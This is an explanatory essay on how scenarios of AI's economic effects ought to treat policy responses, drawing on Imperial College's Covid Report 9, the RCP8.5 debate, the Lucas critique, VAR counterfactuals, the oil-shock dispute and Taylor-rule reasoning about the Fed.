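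An AI scenario that holds policy fixed should give a cut-off date and list its exceptions. For example, Congress has extended unemployment insurance in past recessions, so a writer has to decide whether "existing law" includes another extension.

### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London published their ninth report on Covid-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). They simulated the spread of the virus from person to person through homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community. In their central case, each person infected at the start passes the virus to 2.4 others on average. They projected that if nobody did anything, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million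 in the United States.

The figures assume no government measures and no change in how people behave, a combination the team called unlikely. People would probably have stayed at home more even without an order. Someone who subtracts the deaths under a lockdown from 510,000 therefore credits the government with lives that private caution would have saved. The 510,000 figure also leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, which is an error in the other direction.

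The team also estimated deaths in Great Britain under several other assumptions about policy.

| Policy assumption | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| About three months of isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s apart from others | About 250,000 |
| Isolation and quarantine throughout, with distancing for everyone when intensive care cases pass a threshold | 85,000 to 98,000 over two years |
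| The same, with schools and universities also closing at the threshold | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

In the last two rows, the government follows a reaction function. Distancing starts when weekly new intensive care cases pass the threshold and stops when they fall to a quarter of it. With school closures included, a threshold of 60 cases gives 8,700 deaths and a threshold of 400 gives 39,000. Waiting leads to so many more deaths partly because new measures take two to three weeks to affect hospital cases.

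The assumption about policy affects the number of deaths far more than the assumption about how infectious the virus is. If each case infects 2.6 people instead of 2.0, deaths without any response rise by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. Replacing no response with the rule that responds soonest cuts deaths by a factor of almost 60.

BusinessLive's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported 510,000 deaths as the toll "with no mitigating measures at all". Later critics often left out that condition and called the figure a failed prediction. Ferguson and colleagues had made this easier by writing that they "would predict" those deaths.

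Britain recorded more than 150,000 Covid deaths over the next two years, far fewer than in the first row and more than in either of the last two. A real forecast would have had to account for an imperfect government response, vaccines and new variants.

The estimate of 250,000 deaths was more useful to ministers. BusinessLive reported it as the possible toll under their existing plan, which was to isolate suspected cases without restricting the rest of society. Nobody in government was proposing to do nothing, so the choice was between that plan and something stricter.

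### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate researchers argued for longer over a similar misreading. RCP8.5, published in 2011, is a greenhouse gas pathway that climate modellers use as an input, and it assumes no climate policy. It is named for the extra energy reaching the Earth's surface and atmosphere in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) places it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, with carbon dioxide emissions tripling by 2100 and coal use growing fivefold. But many researchers called it "business as usual", and so presented a high-end scenario as the expected future.

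In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop treating this worst case as the most likely outcome, because clean energy had become cheap and coal use had levelled off. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* reports that they found it matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1 per cent, and fitted current and stated policies best up to 2050. They wrote that dropping it would assume "a level of mitigation that did not occur".

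The two sides disagreed partly because their purposes differed. Schwalm and his co-authors wanted to assess physical risks up to mid-century, while Hausfather and Peters objected to a common account of where the world was heading by 2100. But the 1 per cent match is weak evidence even for the defenders' case, because a running total since 2005 changes little when annual emissions change direction. By the defenders' own estimate, pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would lower it by less than 1 per cent. According to *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), annual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway.

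*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) uses projections in which emissions in 2100 have well under a 1 per cent chance of exceeding those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The pathway was therefore a poor choice as a forecast for the end of the century. An engineer sizing a sea wall could still reasonably test it against extreme warming, because the climate may react more strongly to emissions than the central estimates suggest.

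The next generation of climate scenarios handles policy better. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, partly because climate policy had emerged. Their seven new scenarios no longer include a world without climate policy. The medium scenario holds policy fixed at what governments had implemented by 2025, while others explore what happens if governments weaken or strengthen it.

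*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates warming by 2100 at 2.9°C if policy is frozen, 3.3°C if governments roll it back and 1.6°C in the lowest scenario. The scenarios' designers present the frozen one as a benchmark and warn against reading it as the most likely. AI scenario writers could likewise use frozen policy as a benchmark, alongside runs in which policy gets better or worse. From a frozen run alone, readers may infer that any policy change would help, but governments can also make things worse, as the insurance regulators do in the Citrini memo.

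### Separating the pathway from the policy

Climate modellers can swap policies in and out because they keep policy separate from the rest of the scenario. In *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) put population, economic growth and technology into a "socioeconomic pathway" with no climate policy in it, and put climate policy into a separate set of "shared climate policy assumptions". The pathway can then serve as a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy.

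A policy assumption specifies goals, such as a cap on emissions; measures, such as a carbon tax; and obstacles, such as a group of countries that refuse to take part before 2040. To decide whether a borderline policy belongs in the pathway or the policy assumption, a modeller asks whether governments would adopt it even if they had no concern about the climate. A renewable power quota that a country adopts to secure its energy supply is part of the pathway. If the country later tightens the quota to cut emissions, the tightening is part of the policy assumption.

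Kriegler and colleagues also show that "no policy change" can mean that a modeller leaves out climate policy entirely, includes the policies already in force, or keeps existing policies only until they expire. The first option corresponds to the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, and the second is close to the 250,000.

For an AI scenario, the pathway would cover what AI can do, what it costs and how quickly firms adopt it. In the Citrini memo, the pathway is cheap AI replacing office workers. The goal of policy is to support those workers, the measure is the Transition Economy Act, and the obstacle is the quarrel between the parties. If the memo had set these out separately, a critic who accepted its account of the AI could have changed only the obstacle and seen how much of the slump remained. Separating them would also make it easier to compare different writers' scenarios. As Kriegler and colleagues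 point out, two estimates of what it costs to cut emissions are not directly comparable if one assumes a global carbon market and the other a patchwork of national schemes.

Some policies are inconsistent with the scenario they are paired with. Hostile regional blocs would not set up a global carbon market, and a deadlocked Congress would not pass a trillion-dollar programme in a month. Modellers sometimes run an idealised policy anyway to see what the best response could achieve, which is fair if they label the scenario as inconsistent.

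Policy is harder to separate from the pathway when it changes the pathway. Hausfather and colleagues note that solar power became cheap partly because Germany and Japan subsidised it and China invested heavily in it, so solar panels would have been more expensive without those policies. A tax on computing could similarly slow AI. Climate policy usually takes years to have such effects, but a central bank can move markets in minutes. An AI scenario writer can list the starting assumptions separately, but has to let them affect each other once the scenario begins.

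### When a fixed policy misleads

Frozen policy does the most damage when someone attaches a probability to the result. Suppose a wave of AI-driven layoffs has already begun, and "harm" means a depression. There is a 25 per cent chance that no effective response follows. Without an effective response the chance of harm is 80 per cent, and with one it is 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the sum works the same way with any others:

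(0.25 × 0.80) + (0.75 × 0.15) = 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31

The chance of harm is 31 per cent. A model that holds policy fixed gives 80 per cent, more than two and a half times the true figure. A model that assumes the response always works gives 15 per cent, about half the true figure.

The estimated chance of harm depends heavily on how likely the institutions are to fail. It rises by 6.5 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the chance of no effective response. Someone who thinks failure is as likely as success would put the chance of harm at about 48 per cent. Two people who agree on everything about AI can therefore still give very different estimates of harm if they disagree about the institutions.

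The frozen run is still useful for studying what a disaster would look like. Of the 31 points, 20 come from cases without an effective response, so if harm occurs, the chance that the response failed is about 64 per cent. But it is a mistake to quote 80 per cent as the chance of disaster.

The 80 per cent also has to be the rate of harm in cases where the response actually fails. Responses may fail most often when the shock is worst. A cyberattack that shuts down payment systems, for instance, also makes it harder for the Treasury to send anyone money. If harm follows in 95 per cent of the cases where the response fails, the total rises to 35 per cent. A modeller who takes an average shock and removes the response from the model would miss this increase.

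Holding policy fixed also misleads when people act on the policy they expect. Depositors who trust a government guarantee have little reason to withdraw their money. If a writer removes the guarantee but keeps the depositors calm, their behaviour depends on a rescue that the scenario has ruled out. The scenario needs either a bank run or a reason why depositors still expect help. CBO avoids a similar contradiction by assuming that Social Security will pay benefits in full. Workers who expected a 28 per cent cut would presumably save more and spend less beforehand, so their present behaviour fits full payment better than the cut the law requires. Expectations also make it harder to estimate a policy's effects from past data, because people formed their habits under the old policy.

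Freezing one actor while others move can distort a scenario in either direction. CBO assumes that Congress will not act but the Fed will respond, which does little harm in a year when it expects unemployment of 4.6 per cent. In a slump as deep as the Citrini memo's, the same assumption would leave the Fed to provide the whole policy response, and it would soon reach the lower bound on interest rates. Readers might conclude that monetary policy cannot cope with AI, when much of the trouble came from the writer's decision to hold Congress fixed. Letting Congress act while holding firms fixed makes policy look too effective. If Congress subsidises wages and employers do not react, every subsidised job counts as a job saved, although real employers would claim the money for staff they meant to keep anyway.

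Van Vuuren and colleagues accept a distortion of this kind. They assume in their scenarios that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage. They acknowledge that the assumption matters most in the warmest scenarios, where heat and floods could slow growth and so change emissions.

### Scenarios that provoke a response

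Publishing a scenario can itself change policy. On the day Report 9 came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson "closed down social life" in Britain, in BusinessLive's words. People involved in the decision said the study had helped to change the government's position, according to Medical Brief's *The Imperial College London study that overnight changed UK govt's COVID-19 strategy*. The study was not the only influence, since ministers could also see what was happening in Italy, and many countries had already brought in similar measures.

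A scenario is *self-defeating* if it provokes a response that stops it from coming true. The claim that 510,000 people would die if nobody reacted was never tested, because people did react. Some readers took the claim as a forecast of actual deaths, and the lower death toll refutes only that forecast.

This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster does not happen can claim to have prevented it. One check is to look at numbers that the response should not have changed much. Ferguson and colleagues, for example, assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, and later studies could test that figure whatever the government did. Another check is to ask whether doing nothing would probably have led to the disaster.

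RCP8.5 does only moderately well on that second check. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new climate scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the world had made a once plausible future implausible by lowering the path of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues attribute less of the change to action. Expected warming in 2100 under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than in RCP8.5, but the average no-policy scenario was already about 1°C lower, which leaves roughly 0.7°C, or two fifths of the gap, to attribute to progress in policy and technology. They add that nobody can know what would have happened without that progress.

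A forecaster whom officials listen to has a harder problem, because publishing a forecast changes the chance of harm. Suppose, in the earlier sum, that the chance of no effective response is 50 per cent minus half the chance of harm that the forecaster publishes. If the published forecast is 80 per cent, alarmed officials cut the chance of no effective response to 10 per cent, and the real chance of harm falls to about 22 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, officials relax, and the real chance rises to about 43 per cent. Only a forecast of about 36 per cent stays accurate once officials respond to it.

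The exaggerated forecast leads to the least harm in this example, so anyone who wants governments to act may be tempted to exaggerate. The problem comes later, when officials remember that the forecast didn't come true. In May 2026 President Trump announced that RCP8.5 had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as if it had been a prediction. A year earlier, a White House order had attacked the use of RCP8.5 by citing scientists' own warnings not to present it as a likely outcome. Researchers who called the pathway "business as usual" had made both attacks easier.

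Publishing an economic scenario can also help bring it about, a risk that epidemic models mostly avoid. If the windfall tax that Alap Shah called for prevented a slump, the Citrini memo would have been self-defeating. But households that read about coming layoffs may save more, and lenders may pull back from the companies a scenario names, which would weaken demand and bring the slump closer. A writer who expects a large audience should therefore consider how investors and employers will react, as well as officials.

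## Estimating how much a policy response changes the outcome

To judge how much a policy response matters, a scenario writer has to estimate what would have happened without it. Data from past recessions already include the effects of central banks' responses, so the writer can't get this estimate by fitting a model to those recessions and rerunning it with the central bank removed.

Suppose a slump would add two percentage points to unemployment if nobody responded. The central bank cuts its interest rate by two points, and each point of the cut lowers unemployment by half a point, so unemployment rises by only one point. If the bank reacts in the same way to every slump, the two-point rise never appears in the data. Unemployment goes up whenever the bank cuts rates, so a careless analyst could conclude that the cuts cause the rise.

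Economists try to separate a policy's effects from those of the conditions that prompted it by studying *policy shocks*, the changes in interest rates that they cannot predict from the state of the economy. If a central bank cuts rates when there is no slump, what happens next is more likely to be the effect of the cut. But *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks* (Bernanke, Gertler and Watson, 1997) reports that these shocks typically explain less than 20 per cent of the variation in US output. Most changes in the Fed's rate are predictable reactions to events, and a scenario writer needs to evaluate those reactions.

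### The Lucas critique

People also change their behaviour when they learn that policy has changed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that a model fitted under one policy can therefore give wrong answers about another, however well it fits the past. A simplified version of one of his examples has two equations:

- output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)
- expected inflation = 2 + ρ × (last year's inflation − 2)

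In the first equation, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected. The second depends on the central bank's policy. Inflation averages 2 per cent, and ρ is the share of any excess that the bank allows to persist into the next year. Firms know the policy and form their expectations from it. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 0.5ρ × last year's inflation − (1 − ρ)

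An economist who has data only on output and inflation would estimate this combined equation. If the bank lets 80 per cent of excess inflation persist, the coefficient on last year's inflation is −0.4. If the bank then announces a tougher policy under which only 20 per cent persists, and firms believe it, the coefficient becomes −0.1.

Say inflation was 7 per cent last year and falls to 3 per cent under the new policy. The old equation predicts that output will be 1.5 per cent below normal, but firms expected 3 per cent inflation, so output doesn't fall. The prediction is wrong because the −0.4 described how firms behaved under the old policy, not because the economist made a statistical error.

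The same problem affects estimates of how households spend government payments. With invented but reasonable values in Lucas's formulas, an equation fitted to past incomes predicts that a $1,000 payment raises spending by $387 in the first year. Households would spend $900 of it if they knew they would receive $1,000 every year, but only about $45 if they knew the payment was a one-off, spreading the rest over later years. Real households with few savings would spend more of a one-off payment, but the fitted equation would still predict the same spending for both kinds of payment.

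Firms can react more strongly to a temporary policy than to a permanent one. An investment tax credit that will soon expire, for example, gives them a reason to invest before it ends. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of such a credit as if firms expected it to last forever. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year on average, after an average of five years without one, could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as their method implied. He expected a smaller multiple if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

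Lucas accepted that existing models forecast the next few quarters well. He also thought economists could evaluate fiscal rules "built into the tax structure in a stable and well-understood way", but saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of one-off tax measures. By that standard, automatic stabilisers are easier to evaluate than discretionary responses.

### Conditional forecasts

A *vector autoregression* (VAR) is a model that predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. Analysts can use it to make a *conditional forecast*, which fixes the future path of one variable, such as the interest rate, and predicts the rest. Analysts commonly published such forecasts without probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1999) developed methods for calculating the full distribution of outcomes, including uncertainty about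 the model's coefficients.

An analyst can use a conditional forecast to answer two questions about the same interest rate cut. In the slump example, if the analyst specifies only a two-point cut, the model predicts that unemployment will rise by one point, because the bank normally cuts that much only in a slump. If the analyst also specifies that the cut is a surprise with no slump behind it, the model predicts that unemployment will fall by one point. The second forecast is the one needed to estimate the effect of a cut, while the first suits an investor who has learned that rates will fall and wants to know what that implies about the economy.

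An analyst can hold the interest rate fixed during a crisis by adding a policy surprise each month just large enough to cancel the central bank's usual response. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha used this method in the 1990s. Its weakness is that households and firms in the model never learn to stop expecting the usual response, so its absence surprises them every month. Sims and Zha defended the method for departures from normal policy that are not too large or too long, since real people would also need time to notice.

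### The oil-shock debate

US recessions after the 1960s followed jumps in the oil price, but they also followed increases in the Fed's interest rate. Economists therefore disagreed about how much of the damage came from oil and how much from the Fed's response to it. The only episode in which oil prices jumped while interest rates barely moved came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. A recession followed, but one case was not enough to settle the disagreement.

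Bernanke and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression to monthly data from 1965 to 1995, predicting each month's values from those of the previous seven months. They measured oil shocks by how far the price rose above its highest level of the previous 12 months. In their model, a 10 per cent shock lowers output by about 0.25 per cent, and the Fed raises its rate by about 0.8 percentage points within a year. They then used a surprise policy change each month to hold the Fed's rate fixed. In another version, bond traders knew from the start that the rate would stay fixed, while everyone else behaved as before.

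Holding the Fed's interest rate fixed removed most of the fall in output, but inflation was higher. In a more cautious version, the Fed's response still accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the fall. With the rate fixed throughout, the simulated economy had no recession in 1974–75 and only a modest slowdown in 1979–83. As a check, the team simulated a rate rise of similar size without an oil shock, and output fell by almost the same amount.

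Sims, commenting on the paper when it came out, agreed that the Fed's response probably mattered but did not agree that a different policy could have prevented the losses. When the simulations held the interest rate fixed, prices rose explosively, so people would have expected the Fed to abandon the policy. He thought bond traders would be the first to realise this, yet in the second version of the simulation they were the only ones who believed in the policy. He would have preferred a slower or smaller response, which the Fed could have sustained.

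Hamilton and Herrera (2004), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, raised two objections. One was that the Fed probably could not have carried out the policy, which required an interest rate nine percentage points below its actual level in 1974. Printing enough money to lower the rate that far would have raised expected inflation, and with it interest rates. In the working-paper version, the simulation for a typical oil shock needed the Fed to set a lower rate than people expected for 36 months in a row. If people forecast without bias, each surprise is as likely to be up as down, so the chance of 36 downward surprises in a row is about one in 70 billion.

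Hamilton and Herrera also objected that seven months of past data were too few. The earlier studies they compared had all found the largest effect of an oil shock in the fourth quarter after it, which a seven-month model leaves out. Bernanke and colleagues had chosen seven months with a standard criterion that penalises extra coefficients. To test that choice, Hamilton and Herrera generated 10,000 artificial histories in which seven months were enough. A 12-month model improved the fit by more than it did in the real data in only 23 of those histories.

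With 12 months of past data, the estimated effect of an oil shock on output roughly doubled. Holding the interest rate fixed then did little to prevent the downturn and nearly doubled the rise in prices. Bernanke and colleagues had noticed part of this, reporting in a footnote to their 1997 paper that with 12 months of data, a fixed rate no longer removes the output loss after two years. In that version, the Fed raises its rate and then soon cuts it below normal, so a fixed rate is not an easier policy over the whole period.

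In a 2004 reply, Bernanke, Gertler and Watson answered the doubts about feasibility, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, by simulating a Fed that holds its rate flat for one year and then responds to inflation, which requires far fewer surprises. In the reply, a 10 per cent oil shock lowers output by at most 0.7 per cent, nearly three times the 1997 estimate. They still attributed at least half of the lost output to the Fed.

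Hamilton and Herrera had the better case on the number of months, since the data clearly supported more than seven. Both sides used the same 30 years of data, but that choice alone changed the Fed's estimated share of the damage from most of it to very little. The averages may also hide a change in the Fed's behaviour. Kilian and Lewis, in *Does the Fed Respond to Oil Price Shocks?*, found no evidence of a systematic response to oil shocks after 1987, so a model fitted to the whole period combines at least two reaction functions.

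### Testing whether an intervention is modest

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, offer a way to judge how large a policy change an analyst can reliably simulate this way. They call a change modest if it would not lead people to believe that the central bank had adopted a new way of setting policy. Their test compares the effect of the planned policy surprises with the usual effect of ordinary ones. If the planned effect is more than about twice the usual size, people would probably notice the change, and the Lucas critique applies.

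Suppose that a surprise cut of one point has no effect on output in the same quarter, raises it by 0.2 per cent in the next, and keeps it 0.4 per cent higher after that. The bank's ordinary surprises are about half a point, up or down. An analyst wants to simulate a bank that sets its rate half a point lower than people expect in each of four quarters. By the fourth quarter:

- planned effect = 0.5 × (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 per cent
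- usual effect = 0.5 × √(0² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.3 per cent
- ratio = 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.7

The usual effect is smaller because ordinary surprises go in both directions and partly cancel out. A ratio of 1.7 passes the test. The policy fails if the bank surprises people by a full point each quarter, which raises the ratio to 3.3, or if the half-point surprises continue for eight quarters, which raises it to 2.6. A bank can therefore reveal a new policy through small moves if it keeps making them in the same direction.

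Hamilton and Herrera applied the test to the oil simulations. The 1973 simulation failed because holding the Fed's rate at 4 per cent after the shock would have added about 5 per cent to output after four years, while a modest policy could have added no more than about 2 per cent. The 1979 simulation also failed, and the 1990 simulation failed narrowly.

According to Leeper and Zha, many of the changes that the Fed routinely considers meet this standard and can still have worthwhile effects on the economy. Harrison (2014), a Bank of England economist, recommends the same standard for simulations in which a central bank announces its future interest rates.

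### Building a different rule from measured shocks

Estimating the effects of larger policy changes requires a method that accounts for people knowing about the change in advance. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in a broad class of models, analysts can do this without knowing the full structure of the economy. They need the measured effects of two kinds of policy shock: surprise changes that take effect at once, and news about later changes.

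The table shows how this works over two quarters, with invented numbers. It estimates how a slump would unfold if the central bank held its rate instead of cutting it by one point.

| | Interest rate, first quarter | Interest rate, second quarter | Unemployment, first quarter | Unemployment, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump with the usual rate cut | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Add a surprise one-point rise | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
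| Add news of a half-point rise next quarter | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Slump with the rate held fixed | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | +2.1 |

The surprise rise cancels the cut in the first quarter but only half of it in the second, because the rise's effect on the rate fades. News of a further half-point rise cancels the rest. Adding up the unemployment columns shows that the usual cut keeps unemployment 0.6 points lower in the second quarter. People learn about both changes at the start, so nothing surprises them later, unlike in the oil simulations.

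The method avoids the Lucas critique only if a shock twice as large has twice the effect on the economy, and the policy rule affects people only through the interest rates they expect. Lucas's full inflation model breaks the second condition because its firms respond less to a rise in prices when inflation is volatile. A rule that made inflation more volatile would therefore change the 0.5 in the first equation.

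The evidence is also incomplete because economists have measured the effects of some policy surprises and announcements, but not of news about policy in every future quarter. McKay and Wolf suggest ways to work with a limited set of shocks, such as looking for the combination that comes closest to the desired rule.

### Applying these methods to an AI shock

A scenario writer needs to know how the economy would develop under the usual policy and how much a different policy would change that. Past data cannot show how the economy would develop after an unprecedented AI shock, but they may help estimate the effect of changing the policy.

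McKay and Wolf's method is therefore the most useful of the four. The writer would have to invent the table's first row or take it from a theoretical model, but could fill the next two with effects measured in ordinary times. Using those effects assumes that interest rates still affect hiring as they did before. In the Citrini memo, firms that are short of money buy AI to replace staff. If cheaper credit helped them replace staff faster, a rate cut would save fewer jobs than predicted from past data, and might eliminate some.

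Estimates based on small rate changes may also not apply to large ones, because the effects may not grow in proportion. Most measured interest-rate surprises are a fraction of a percentage point, while the Fed's 2026 stress scenario includes a cut of 3.6 points. After a cut that large, the lower bound on interest rates limits any further cuts.

Conditional forecasts from a VAR work less well. If an analyst specifies only a rise in unemployment, a VAR predicts an ordinary recession, just as the Fed's stress-test model does. If the analyst also specifies that output keeps growing, the VAR can produce a forecast only by combining shocks that have rarely or never occurred together. That forecast deserves little trust, although the size of the shocks is a useful measure of how far the scenario lies outside past experience.

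The modesty test can still rule out some policy assumptions. Delaying a Fed rate cut by one quarter might pass, but holding the rate at 3.7 per cent while unemployment rises by 5.5 points would almost certainly fail. A VAR therefore cannot reliably estimate the effects of holding policy fixed, which scenario writers often want to show. Passing is also weaker evidence than usual in an AI scenario, because the test assumes that people start with settled beliefs about the Fed. If officials are openly debating whether rate cuts can help workers displaced by AI, even a small surprise could convince people that policy has changed.

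A new programme, such as the memo's dividend from AI infrastructure, has no history from which these methods could estimate its effect. A writer can use evidence from similar payments, but has to specify whether households expect the money to continue. In the earlier example, that expectation determines whether they spend $45 or $900 of each $1,000.

If the data don't show how large a response's effect is, the writer can try a range of values. Suppose each point of rate cuts lowers peak unemployment by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The 10 per cent peak in the Fed's scenario already reflects the usual response, so without the 3.6-point cut the peak would be between 10.7 and 12.9 per cent. If mortgage lenders in the story fail once unemployment passes 12 per cent, they would survive without the cut at the low end of the range but fail at the high end, and the writer should show both outcomes.

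## Writing the central bank's response

In November 2026, with AI investment booming, nearly all Fed officials expected to raise interest rates in December, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Fed minutes*. Many AI scenarios assume the opposite, that the Fed will cut rates when trouble comes.

A scenario writer can work out the central bank's response in five steps: classify the shock, estimate inflation and slack (idle workers and unused capacity), apply a reaction function, check whether its interest rate has reached the lower bound, and decide on asset purchases and emergency lending.

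### Classifying the shock

AI can cause at least four kinds of shock that call for different responses. These shocks also move the *neutral interest rate*, the inflation-adjusted rate at which policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

| Shock | Slack | Inflation | Neutral rate | Likely first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain: the same workers produce more | Rises if spending lags behind capacity | Falls or holds steady | Probably rises | Depends on spending |
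| Fall in demand: laid-off workers and worried households spend less | Rises | Falls | Falls | Cut |
| Investment boom: firms build data centres and buy chips | Falls | Rises | Rises | Raise |
| Asset-price crash: AI shares and loans lose value | Rises within months | Falls, with a delay | Falls | Cut if inflation allows, and lend if markets seize up |

A single scenario can contain all four, so the writer should give each one a date. The investment boom tends to come first, because firms have to buy chips and electricity before AI can make anyone more productive. A crash may follow if the returns disappoint. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) gives two precedents. Railway bankruptcies in the early 1890s weakened American banks before the Panic of 1893, and the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks strained bond markets in the early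 2000s. A writer who includes a crash should therefore specify who lent the money for the boom.

Layoffs are the hardest event to classify. As Imas argues, they reduce demand only if owners save more of the gains than others will borrow and spend. Otherwise the shock is a productivity gain, however many people lose their jobs.

### Estimating inflation and slack

Economists measure slack with the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds its potential. Potential output is what the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up, so a negative gap means slack. If a scenario gives only unemployment, the writer can convert it using the ratio in the Fed's stress-test model:

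output gap = −1.4 × (unemployment − natural rate of unemployment)

The natural rate is the unemployment that remains when spending is neither too weak nor too strong. A rough equation then gives inflation:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.25 × output gap + direct price effects

The 0.25 is an assumption, and a careful writer would try other values. Direct price effects cover goods that AI makes scarcer or cheaper. For example, data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips, and smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record.

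### Applying a rule

The Fed's stress-test model uses a version of the Taylor rule. The original, from 1993, is simpler:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first two terms add up to the nominal neutral rate. If the neutral real rate is 1 per cent and inflation is 2 per cent, the nominal neutral rate is 3 per cent. The third term compares inflation with the Fed's 2 per cent target. Together, the second and third terms raise the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. If the bank raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation, the real interest rate would fall just when the bank was trying to restrain borrowing. The last term lowers the rate when there is slack in the economy.

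As an example with invented numbers, suppose the economy starts with inflation on target and unemployment at its natural rate of 4.2 per cent. In one scenario, an investment boom lowers unemployment to 3.7 per cent, while more expensive chips and electricity add 1.3 percentage points to inflation. In the other, layoffs due to AI cause a slump in spending, and unemployment reaches 8.2 per cent.

| | Start | Investment boom | Slump in demand |
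|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral real rate | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Inflation | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 × (inflation − 2) | 0 | +0.75 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 × output gap | 0 | +0.35 | −2.8 |
| Interest rate | 3.0 | 6.1 | −2.4 |

The same technology can therefore justify doubling the interest rate or cutting it to zero. Fed officials consult rules like this one but are not bound by them, so a writer should treat the result as a guide to the direction and rough size of the response.

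The Fed also tends to change its interest rate gradually. It has eight scheduled meetings a year and usually moves the rate by a quarter of a point, so raising it from 3 to 6 per cent would take about a year and a half. Cuts can be much faster. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by 1.5 points in 12 days.

### When the rate reaches the lower bound

In the slump, the rule gives −2.4 per cent, but the Fed would probably stop at about 0.1 per cent, leaving its rate 2.5 points too high for the economy. Each one-point rise in the neutral rate reduces this gap by one point, so an AI boom could help the Fed in a later crash by raising the neutral rate. The Fed also had more room to cut in late 2026, when its rate was near 3.9 per cent, than just before the pandemic, when it was about 1.6 per cent.

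Asset purchases (quantitative easing) can cover part of the shortfall by lowering long-term interest rates, including mortgage rates. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, estimated in 2020 that purchases and promises about future rates could together provide as much stimulus as cutting rates by about three percentage points. By that estimate, the Fed could only just offset this slump, but not one twice as deep. Purchases also have less effect when long-term rates are already very low. Once the Fed reaches these limits, the scenario depends on government spending and transfers.

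Emergency lending is meant for sound borrowers who can't get funding because lenders have panicked. The Fed can lend beyond the banks only in unusual and urgent circumstances and with the Treasury secretary's approval, and the law bars it from lending to insolvent borrowers. In the Citrini memo's scenario, such lending could help a solvent life insurer that was short of cash, but it could not restore the value of loans to software companies whose customers had left for AI.

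The Fed can lend freely and raise interest rates at the same time. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed offered to lend to banks against the face value of their bonds. Ten days later it raised rates, because inflation was still high. So a financial crisis in a scenario doesn't by itself imply a rate cut.

### Warsh's three scenarios

Kevin Warsh, who is Fed chair in the Citrini memo's fictional scenario, took that job in 2026. On 16 November he told a Fed conference in San Francisco that Fed staff had begun using simple models to generate AI scenarios, and he described three.

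Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes three scenarios. In the most optimistic, AI raises productivity and benefits both workers and owners of capital. Growth stays above its long-run average and the economy remains close to full employment. In the second, growth is also above average, but AI displaces workers and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and unemployment rises more sharply. The economy slows and eventually recovers, "but without the productivity gains".

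Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) quotes more of the speech, in which he also warned that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate". Assigning each scenario a one-third chance would ignore both statements.

Stan (2026) noted in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* that Warsh did not discuss interest rates or AI's effect on inflation, so a writer who borrows the scenarios has to add both. In the optimistic scenario, inflation might stay at 2 per cent with no slack in the economy while the neutral real rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The Taylor rule would then raise the interest rate from 3 to 3.5 per cent, even though inflation is on target.

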